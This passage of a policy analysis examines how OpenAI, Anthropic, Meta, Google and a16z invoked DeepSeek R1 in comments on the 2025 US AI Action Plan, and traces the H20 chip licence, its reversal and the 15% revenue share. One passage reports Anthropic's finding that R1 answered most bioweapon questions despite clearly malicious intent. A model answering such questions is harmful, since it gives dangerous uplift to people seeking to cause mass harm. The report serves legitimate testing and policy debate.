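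The decision to write a plan came before the DeepSeek shock, but companies drafted their comments on it while Washington was still talking about R1. They also knew what the White House wanted to hear, because its *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) called the plan a first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance".

Comments on the AI Action Plan were due by 15 March 2025. Mintz (2025) reported an early count of 8,755, and NITRD, the federal office that collected them, eventually posted 10,068. Many had little to do with China. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* that IBM wanted agencies to use AI to find fraud, and that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, wanted full funding for the AI Safety Institute.

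Shortly before the deadline, Axios (2025) reported that two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, would meet administration officials and congressional Republicans to ask for stronger export controls. Their meetings included one with the House committee on competition with China.

### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

In OpenAI's submission, its vice president for global affairs called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" (Lehane, 2025). He compared building on DeepSeek's models to relying on Huawei equipment, arguing that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

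Lehane's description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" goes further than his evidence. He pointed to Chinese laws that let the government demand user data, but those laws apply to any company in China. He gave no details of DeepSeek's ownership or of any subsidy it had received. A month later, the House Select Committee alleged that DeepSeek had links to state-connected suppliers, but such links would not amount to state control.

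He was more careful about R1's abilities, writing that it was at best equal to several American models. He thought R1 mattered because it showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

One of OpenAI's main requests was that the government support the view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data and American developers cannot.

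R1 is a weak example for that argument. It improved on V3 mostly through training on mathematics and programming problems that software can check, and more books or newspaper articles would not have supplied that training. V3 needed trillions of tokens of text, but American companies had also been training on copyrighted text for years, and no court had ordered a leading developer to stop.

OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills and proposed that companies voluntarily let the federal government test their models in exchange for an exemption from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. His example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, although the governor had vetoed that bill six months earlier. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

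OpenAI's proposed ban on Chinese models would have affected companies running data centres, but not someone who downloaded R1 onto a laptop. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American chips. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, subject to security conditions for their data centres. One possible condition was a ban on Chinese equipment and on models that "violate user privacy and create security risks".

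### Opposite conclusions from the same model

Anthropic (2025) used R1 to argue for government testing. Its staff had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic conceded that R1 was not capable enough to threaten national security directly. It worried that a later model might be much more capable and answer such questions just as readily, and that the developer might release it on the open internet.

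The company therefore asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and give the government the secure computers and specialists needed to run those tests. It thought testing should become mandatory if evidence of critical risks emerged.

Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so it had an interest in the result. CAISI's later jailbreaking results for R1's successor are consistent with Anthropic's, though they came from a different test.

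The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argued that R1 showed how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" could slow American developers and let other countries catch up. It called on the government to punish harmful uses of AI under existing law, not regulate how companies develop models. It also called for the federal government, rather than the states, to lead in regulating the market for models. The argument has the same weakness as David Sacks's, since China regulates its developers too.

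Meta was worried about possible limits on its open-weight Llama models. It told the White House that export controls on such models would allow "Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. But Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", without specifying which.

These disagreements were possible because R1 had several notable features. OpenAI emphasised that it was Chinese, Meta that it was open, Anthropic that it had weak safeguards, and a16z that it was close to the American models. All four descriptions were accurate, but none is enough to determine what the government should do.

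Google's submission (2025) does not mention DeepSeek, yet it contains many of OpenAI's main requests: one federal framework in place of state laws on advanced models, access to copyrighted material for training, faster permits for power lines and fewer burdens from the Diffusion Rule. Google also asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models. Google has similar interests to OpenAI and made similar requests without citing DeepSeek, so OpenAI would probably have made its requests even if DeepSeek had not released R1.

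### Anthropic and the H20

Anthropic asked the administration to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. It argued that the H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training but "excel[s] at text generation", which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. Anthropic did not name DeepSeek in that part of its submission, and it was The Decoder that connected the argument to reasoning models such as R1.

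The technical point is sound because R1 generated many answers to each practice problem during training, and a chip that generates text quickly would shorten that stage. R1 is evidence that H20s would be useful for this kind of training, but DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s.

Amodei had linked DeepSeek to chip policy more directly in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", an essay published two days after the share fall. He argued that V3's low cost roughly fitted the existing trend of falling prices, and that export controls mattered more now that Chinese engineers had shown they could compete.

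Anthropic's other proposals dealt with smuggling. Under the Diffusion Rule, buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign security agreements with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Finally, it asked for more money for BIS.

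OpenAI's similar suggestion about chips drew less notice. Lehane wrote that the controls on China could expand to cover chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL [reinforcement learning] training", which describes the H20, though he did not name it.

### The plan of 23 July

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The 28-page plan recommends more than 90 federal actions. Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office, was the main drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Trump presented the plan at an event hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology and security group, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

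*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's three parts, which cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The first recommends removing rules that slow AI, encouraging open-weight models, using more AI in government, and researching how models work and how to control them. The second covers permits, the electricity grid, chip factories, and training for electricians and other workers. The third recommends selling American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls better, and testing advanced models for national security risks.

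In the plan's opening statement, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as "global competitors race" to use the technology. The plan does not name DeepSeek, but it directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and government talking points and to look for backdoors in foreign systems.

Trump signed three orders the same day. One sped up permits for data centres. Another directed the Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and services abroad, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

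The export order fits requests from OpenAI and Google for help in foreign markets. Neither company had asked for the order on "woke" AI, which came from the administration's own agenda.

The orders bind federal agencies, but the plan itself is a set of nonbinding goals, as McDermott Will & Emery pointed out in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. Carrying it out required further orders, money or laws. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking witnesses what Congress could do to support it.

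### Requests and results

The table compares the companies' main requests with what the White House put in the plan and what followed. It lists DeepSeek as an argument only where a company cited it to support that request.

| Request | Who made it | Was DeepSeek the argument? | In the AI Action Plan | Done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules instead of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, a16z | Yes for a16z, indirectly for OpenAI, no for Google | Keep federal AI money from states with burdensome rules | Trump's order of December 2025; no general override from Congress |
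| Support for training on copyrighted works as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z | Yes for OpenAI, no for Google | Nothing | White House called training lawful in March 2026 but left the question to courts |
| Ban on risky Chinese models in trusted countries' data centres | OpenAI | Yes | Tests of foreign models, no ban | Bans on DeepSeek in federal systems, but not for private users |
| Government tests for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes for Anthropic | Tests led by CAISI with developers | Voluntary tests of American models; published tests of Chinese ones |
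| Licences for the H20 or similar chips | Anthropic, OpenAI | Not by name | Better enforcement; no mention of the H20 | Requirement in April 2025, reversed in July |
| Changes to the Diffusion Rule | Anthropic (tighter), OpenAI (larger top tier), Google (lighter) | Indirectly for OpenAI | Nothing | Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025 |
| No export controls on American open models | Meta | Yes | Encouragement for open models | Llama available to all federal agencies from September 2025 |
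| Faster permits and more electricity | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | No | Most of the second part | Permitting order of July 2025 |

The company requests that matched the plan most closely were about energy and did not depend on DeepSeek. Anthropic had asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and estimated that training one advanced model would by then take about five gigawatts. OpenAI wanted a national programme of power lines on the scale of the interstate highways. Trump had promised more energy and fewer permits before either company wrote to him.

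Anthropic noted after the plan's launch that many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission. The two do match on energy, federal use of AI and testing. But a recommendation that the company, its competitors and the president all wanted is little evidence of any one company's influence. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and a requirement that developers disclose their safety practices, which the administration had not adopted.

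The three companies wanted different changes to the Diffusion Rule, and the administration dropped the whole rule two months before it published the AI Action Plan. Google, which had complained most about the rule's burden, came closest to getting what it wanted.

### Requests older than R1

OpenAI's own submission is the best evidence against DeepSeek's importance. Lehane wrote that its proposals either came from the company's *Economic Blueprint* or, in the case of copyright, updated it. OpenAI had published the *Blueprint* on 13 January 2025, a week before R1. It had also told a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that training leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible, so DeepSeek gave it a new reason for a request it was already making.

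In a March 2024 submission to the Commerce Department, Meta (2024) argued that open models could make American technology "the standard on which developers around the world build" and spread American values. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) also tied Llama to American leadership that November, when Meta offered the model to national security agencies. In 2025, Meta made the same argument about competition from DeepSeek, which it warned would set "the AI standard on which the world builds" and spread authoritarian values.

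Anthropic had called for rules on testing in October 2024. On 6 January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that chip controls should be tighter. The argument about the H20 and reinforcement learning was more recent, but OpenAI's o1 had already shown in September 2024 how well reinforcement learning could work.

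Spending on lobbying was rising before R1. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. The disclosures give a quarterly total for everything a company lobbied on, so they cannot show how much went to arguments about DeepSeek.

The testing of foreign models is the policy that DeepSeek most plausibly helped to produce. In March, OpenAI asked the government to check them for "back doors or malign influence". CAISI received a similar task in June, and the plan repeated it in July. But members of Congress and witnesses at the April hearing had also raised these concerns, and an official could have thought of examining a popular Chinese model without being asked.

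### The failure of the copyright request

Citing DeepSeek was not enough to win companies a policy on copyright. The plan does not directly address the issue, even though OpenAI made its strongest claim about China there, Meta asked Trump to settle the matter by executive order, and Trump publicly agreed with them. At the plan's launch, he said that nobody could build a successful AI program while paying for every article or book it learned from, and warned that requiring such payments would hold back American companies in competition with China, the law firm WSGR reported.

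The companies faced organised opposition on copyright, but not on permits or electricity. More than 400 film and music stars, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission against weakening copyright. Publishers' groups told the White House that existing law was adequate and that AI companies should buy licences.

In October 2025, a group backed by large technology companies was still asking for an executive order to help them in copyright lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). The White House did not put its view in writing until the following March, when it told Congress in a policy framework that training on copyrighted works was lawful but that courts should decide the question, according to IPO's *White House AI Policy Framework Says AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2026). In the same framework,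 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, which the Senate had refused to do in July 2025.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training on books was fair use, though one stressed that other authors might win with better evidence. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies of books. It remained one of the leading developers, so it seems unlikely that paying for some data would have ended the race.

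### Was the China argument self-serving?

Platformer's columnist wrote that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted "before anyone had heard of" the company, and called OpenAI's prediction about copyright absurd. He disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, but he also criticised Anthropic for leaning on "the specter of DeepSeek". The Open Markets Institute complained more broadly, in *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, that the White House was treating the protection of five dominant American companies as if it were innovation.

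The companies replied that the competition was real. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in a sponsored Axios interview, *Inside the AI race*, that his company took the risks of AI seriously and had published a safety framework, but "we're just going to have to win the race". In 2026 a16z argued that a wider Chinese advance had followed DeepSeek's release. It cited its study with OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models, in which Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of use in some weeks of 2025.

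Companies with billions of dollars at stake will naturally choose the arguments that help them, but Chinese models did improve and win users. Each company request should be judged by whether DeepSeek's example supports it. R1 gave the government a good reason to test powerful open models that it had no part in building, and it strengthened the technical case for restricting the H20. It had much less bearing on copyright or state laws, neither of which explained how DeepSeek had come close to matching the American companies.

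In *The State of American AI Policy*, an a16z discussion, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) named China's rapid progress as one of several causes of Washington's shift from talk of pausing AI to talk of winning. Their account is useful because they were close to the lobbying, but they were also describing their own side's success. Much of the change was already in Trump's campaign platform months before R1 was released.

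The companies soon turned to other comparisons with China. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's attention to chips, data, talent and energy, and asked the White House to close an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. These figures supported a request for power stations much better than R1 did, because DeepSeek was known for using less computing.

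The disagreement over state laws moved into elections. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and favours a single national framework. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard.

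## The H20 chip: licence requirement, reversal and revenue share

In January 2025 Nvidia could sell its H20 chip in China without a licence. By the autumn, the Trump administration had restricted those sales, then agreed to license them and asked for 15% of the proceeds, and the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip. Members of Congress had cited DeepSeek when they asked for the restriction, but the later decisions had more to do with trade and money.

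### Which chip the lawmakers blamed

On 29 January, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Congressmen Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Trump's national security adviser, Michael Waltz. They asked him to consider controls on the H20 and other chips designed for running AI models as part of the review of export controls that Trump had ordered on his first day in office. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), they wrote that DeepSeek's new model had "made extensive use of Nvidia's H20 chip".

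DeepSeek's papers name a different chip, the H800, for training both V3 and R1. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also mentioned the H800 one paragraph later, citing DeepSeek's V3 paper. For the H20, they cited a blog post by the researcher Lennart Heim, which also ran in the newsletter ChinaTalk. But Heim and Huang wrote in that piece that DeepSeek had trained on H800s. They wanted the government to address the H20 because it was still on sale to China and good at running models. The congressmen appear to have presented this recommendation about the H20 as a fact about R1.

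They may still have been partly right. DeepSeek needs chips to run its chatbot as well as to train models, and SemiAnalysis estimated two days later that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 30,000 H20s. Outsiders also cannot fully check what DeepSeek trained on. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* could not confirm the use of H800s, though it calculated that the company's methods would achieve the reported efficiency on them.

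The mix-up matters because the two chips support different arguments. The H800 is evidence that BIS took a year to close a gap in its export controls, but by 2025 that chip already needed a licence, so there was nothing left to ban. The H20 could still be exported without one, and the argument for restricting it depended on what Chinese companies could do with it next, regardless of which chips DeepSeek had used.

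Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley made that argument more carefully in a letter on 3 February to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary (Warren and Hawley, 2025). They called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and said the chips behind it were the H800 and possibly the H100. They blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers for the delay in restricting the H800. They wanted controls on the H20 for a separate reason, saying it would help China use AI in its armed forces and surveillance.

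The senators also asked Lutnick to strengthen Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, act against smuggling and put the Chinese memory maker CXMT on the Entity List. Lutnick had already sounded sympathetic at his confirmation hearing on 29 January, when he said of DeepSeek and Nvidia's chips, "stop using our tools to compete with us", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

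### Why a slow chip suits reasoning models

The H20 computes far more slowly than the H100 but reads its memory faster, which makes it good at running a model like R1.

R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token it writes. Stored as 8-bit numbers, they take up 37 gigabytes, which the chip has to fetch from memory every time. Each parameter needs about two arithmetic operations, so a token takes about 74 billion. The H20 can fetch 4,000 gigabytes and perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. These figures set two limits on how fast it can write for one user:

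memory limit = 4,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 108 tokens per second

computing limit = 296,000 billion ÷ 74 billion = 4,000 tokens per second

The lower of the two limits sets the H20's speed, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. On the same assumptions, an H100 has a memory limit of about 92 tokens per second and a computing limit of about 27,000. Its much faster arithmetic therefore goes largely unused, and the H20 generates tokens about 18% faster. In practice R1 is too big for one chip, and spreading it over several changes the absolute speeds, but the comparison still shows that memory is the limit for both chips.

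The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for several users. Computing speed then matters more, and the H100 can be faster. A reasoning model's long answers favour the H20 again, because for each new token the chip must also fetch the numbers it has stored about all of that user's earlier text, which it usually cannot share between users.

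Heim and Huang pointed out that the same strength helps with reinforcement learning, as Anthropic later argued too, and with generating training data.

In December 2024, BIS introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. The controls applied to memory sold separately, but not to memory already inside an H20.

### Would a ban slow China or help Huawei?

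*The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in April 2025, makes the most detailed case for a ban. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion of H20s, about 1.3 million chips. IFP estimated that delivering them would more than double China's stock of the chip. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made, so making H20s for China used factory capacity that could have supplied American customers.

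Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter, made the opposite case. It argued that controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use computing more efficiently, and that broad controls cost American companies sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May that China would have AI regardless, and that the real question was whether its market would "run on American platforms", according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. He wanted models such as DeepSeek's to keep running on Nvidia chips, partly because that helped American firms see where AI was heading.

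China provided 12.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025, The Standard reported. Still, losing H20 sales seems unlikely to have left Nvidia short of money for research. Compared with a year earlier, its revenue rose 69% in that quarter, to $44.1 billion, according to Nvidia (2025), and 56% in the next, when it sold no H20s to China.

The more serious worry is that banning the H20 would help Huawei. That depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips, and IFP thought it was short of chips. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, reportedly had about 60% of the H100's performance at running models. Huawei had stockpiled enough parts to make only about a million of them, and it had obtained many of those parts through shell companies in breach of US rules. If Huawei could already sell every chip it made, a ban could not bring it many more sales at first.

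A ban would cut China's computing power early, while most of any benefit to Huawei would come over several years. Guaranteed customers would give Huawei money to expand and give programmers a reason to write software for its chips. Allen told Congress in April that weak software was holding Huawei's Ascend chips back, and that DeepSeek's engineers and open-source followers might help fix this. He expected a company like DeepSeek to need several years to move all its work off Nvidia's software.

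Both sides cited DeepSeek as evidence. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that DeepSeek had exploited gaps and slow updates in the controls, and that the US should therefore improve them and restrict the H20. Allen, who blamed late and poorly enforced rules, drew a similar conclusion at the April hearing. According to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*, he asked where China's industry might have been under a different US policy. He complained that America was accepting all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy for "a fraction of the strategic potential benefits".

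R1 alone does not settle Allen's question, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. The best available evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In an interview before R1 came out, he estimated that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing because their training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data, or four times as much in total. He said DeepSeek's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

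Liang's account supports Allen and RAND, but it doesn't refute Brookings, because a shortage can push engineers towards better methods and still leave them with less computing power than they want. His account also counts against the stronger claim that DeepSeek had made American chips unnecessary.

After January, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more H20s because customers wanted DeepSeek's cheap models, according to a February Reuters report cited by Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In China, at least, cheaper AI seems to have increased demand for chips, as the Jevons argument predicts. Some buyers were also stockpiling before a possible ban, so they ordered more chips than they needed at the time.

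### The licence requirement of April

The administration was slow to decide. Fortune (2025) reported that after Huang visited the White House in late January, Trump declined to say whether he would ban more Nvidia sales to China. On 9 April, NPR reported that officials had dropped their plan to restrict the H20 after a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in Florida. Warren cited the report in a protest letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee published.

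The same day, however, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April, officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025). It had announced plans on 14 April to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States with its partners, but the pledge did not get the requirement lifted.

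The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. This closed a gap in the 2023 rule, whose tests did not include memory bandwidth. The Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also applied to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

Officials told Nvidia they were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The United States had restricted chips for that purpose since 2022, even chips that otherwise needed no licence. IFP calculated that a data centre could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer. Staying within the rule would have meant spreading the 1.3 million chips on order over nearly 500 data centres, which no company would sensibly do.

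Neither Nvidia's account of the government's reasons nor the Commerce Department's statement mentioned DeepSeek, but DeepSeek probably contributed to the decision. R1 had shown why chips for running models mattered, DeepSeek's popularity had increased orders for the H20, and four legislators from both parties had asked for controls in letters about the company. But some people had wanted tighter chip rules before R1, and a $16 billion order would have attracted attention anyway. DeepSeek more plausibly affected the decision's timing than the underlying reason for it.

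Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and materials it had agreed to buy, but the final figure was $4.5 billion. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, thought Nvidia was unlikely to find other buyers for such a slow chip. Nvidia sold some H20s outside China in the following months, but not nearly enough to make up for the loss.

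The government imposed the requirement by notifying companies directly, which was much faster than rewriting the rule, as BIS had done over a year for the H800. This also made the policy easy to relax, because officials only had to start approving licences.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A month later the administration loosened another set of chip controls. Biden's officials had written the AI Diffusion Rule partly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through other countries. Its three tiers set different limits:

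- **Close allies.** Eighteen countries could buy advanced chips almost freely, though American cloud companies had to keep a certain share of their computing at home.
- **Most other countries.** Buyers faced caps on how many chips they could import.
- **China and other countries under arms embargoes.** They remained largely cut off.

Nury Turkel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that the rule punished countries with no record of passing chips to China, including several NATO members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania complained that it would divide the European Union's single market. Turkel also feared that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Huawei. Huang had made the same argument about China, but it was stronger for these other countries because the United States had less reason to limit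 their computing.

Warren and Hawley had seen the rule as a way to prevent the kind of evasion they suspected in DeepSeek's case. Smugglers had shipped restricted chips to China through Singapore and other places, and the rule would have limited sales to third countries. But it would not have stopped DeepSeek from buying the H800s it said it used, because Nvidia had sold those in China legally.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with the countries in the middle tier. It promised a replacement, but a year later Nvidia (2026) still described the replacement's scope and timing as uncertain.

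The withdrawal is hard to attribute to DeepSeek. Nvidia and other technology companies had opposed the rule before R1 came out, and the two senators who cited DeepSeek when discussing the rule had asked for a stronger one.

### The July reversal

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The licence requirement stayed in force, but the administration was now willing to approve sales it had blocked three months earlier.

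Lutnick, who in January had wanted China to stop using American tools, defended the change on CNBC the next day. He called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He also made a blunter version of Huang's argument about market share, saying America should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

Lutnick also linked the decision to trade, saying the administration had included the H20 in its deal with Beijing on magnets. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China had restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as a bargaining counter in the talks with Beijing.

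Neither explanation addressed the risk officials had cited in April, that China would use the H20 in supercomputers. The chip was just as useful for that in July, and China still wanted to build supercomputers. Officials might have decided that getting magnets was worth the risk, which is a defensible judgement, but that would mean they had treated the licence requirement as something to trade, whatever their original purpose.

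Democrats objected on that ground. Schumer, Warren, Warner and two colleagues wrote to Lutnick on 28 July that America should not trade away technological advantages "as if they are concessions in a trade negotiation" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*, 2025). They also argued that the H20 was better than anything China could make. Shaheen (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the administration seemed to have won nothing in return, on critical minerals or anything else. She noted that China had tightened its export controls on battery technology the same day.

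Senator Hawley, who had called DeepSeek an export control failure in February, was milder about the H20 decision, calling it "not my favorite thing", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August, as Fortune (2025) reported. It was outdated by American standards, because Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation, Blackwell. But the risk of selling it to China depended on what else Chinese companies could get. IFP judged the H20 far better for running models than any chip that non-American companies sold in China.

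### Was the 15% payment legal?

The Financial Times reported on 10 August that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China (Windows Central, *NVIDIA and AMD will pay 15% for the right to sell*, 2025). Trump confirmed the revenue share the next day and said he had first asked for 20%. Bessent suggested the arrangement could be a model for other companies (Gordon, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, 2025).

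Krishnamoorthi asked the administration what legal authority it had for the arrangement. He said the arrangement showed China and America's allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Lawyers and former officials identified two ways it might violate the law.

The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because it had the characteristics of a tax, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* explained. The fee rose with the value of the cargo, regardless of how the ship used the port. The revenue share would also rise with the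 value of the chips sold, and it would pay for no service, so it would probably fail the same test.

The administration could argue in its defence that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to China has not left any American state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the constitutional case against the revenue share would be weaker for such chips, even though American export controls still apply to them.

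The second problem is harder to avoid because it arises wherever the goods are shipped from. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with" an export licence application, including for receiving, handling or assessing it. A writer for Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the revenue share was such a fee because Trump's statements suggested that the companies would not have received licences without agreeing to pay.

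The words "in connection with" are broad, and a company whose licence depends on a payment has little real choice. This undercuts the reply the administration could make, that the companies had volunteered a share of later sales and nobody had charged them for an application. A BIS official did tell Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not list the payment as a condition, and the Tax Policy Center thought officials wanted to present the government as a kind of business partner. But without that condition, Nvidia has no written obligation to meet, which also weakens the government's position.

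The statute therefore provides the stronger objection, but someone with the right to sue would have to raise it in court. Nvidia wanted the licences, so it had little reason to challenge them. Lawfare suggested that competing chipmakers, cloud companies or American customers facing longer waits for chips might be able to show that the deal harmed them.

The White House gave no detailed legal defence of the arrangement that August. Its spokesperson, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it", Tom's Hardware reported. She added that the arrangement might extend to other companies.

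The administration never put the arrangement into a regulation. On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials had expressed only an "expectation" of receiving 15%, and the company warned investors that any request for the money could lead to lawsuits. In May 2026 Nvidia again reported that the government had published no rule requiring the payment. When the administration later wanted 25% of the proceeds from a faster chip, the H200, it collected the money as a tariff on chips entering the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*. This choice suggests that officials knew a direct charge on exports was vulnerable to legal challenge.

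### What 15% came to

Early estimates suggested the government would receive billions. HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip* cited an estimate that Nvidia would have sold about $23 billion of H20s to China without the ban. In late August, Kress told investors that Nvidia might sell up to $5 billion of H20s to China in the quarter to October if political tensions eased.

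Nvidia reported selling about $50 million of H20s in that quarter, according to TrendForce, or 1% of the most Kress had thought possible. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts H20 revenue under the new licences at about $60 million for the financial year to January 2026.

| H20 sales to China | Revenue | 15% share |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sales without a ban | $23 billion | $3.45 billion |
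| Kress's highest estimate for August to October 2025 | $5 billion | $750 million |
| Reported for August to October 2025 | About $50 million | About $7.5 million |
| Reported under the licences to January 2026 | About $60 million | About $9 million |

The government's share would have been about $9 million, or 0.2% of the $4.5 billion charge that Nvidia took after the April restriction. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid even that much.

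### Beijing discourages purchases

American licensing delays explain part of the shortfall. Nvidia received its first licences in August, about a month after the US government had promised them. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

At the end of July, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia whether H20s could be tracked or switched off remotely. The suspicion arose partly because members of Congress had proposed making chipmakers build in location tracking to catch smugglers, and IFP had recommended something similar in its paper on the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor or remote switch. In August, Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were urging companies, especially those with links to the state, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times also reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction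 had offended Chinese leaders.

Beijing also had an economic motive, since every H20 a Chinese company did not buy was a possible sale for Huawei or another domestic chipmaker. That month DeepSeek released V3.1, which it had adapted for Chinese-made chips, and shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose sharply.

This counts against the argument that selling the H20 would keep China dependent on American technology. The strategy needed Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing preferred to help its own industry. Huang's supporters could answer that Chinese officials had learned from the April restriction not to rely on Nvidia, and that steady sales might have kept more customers. The two explanations are hard to separate because China had been trying to replace American chips for years, and the restriction gave it another reason to hurry.

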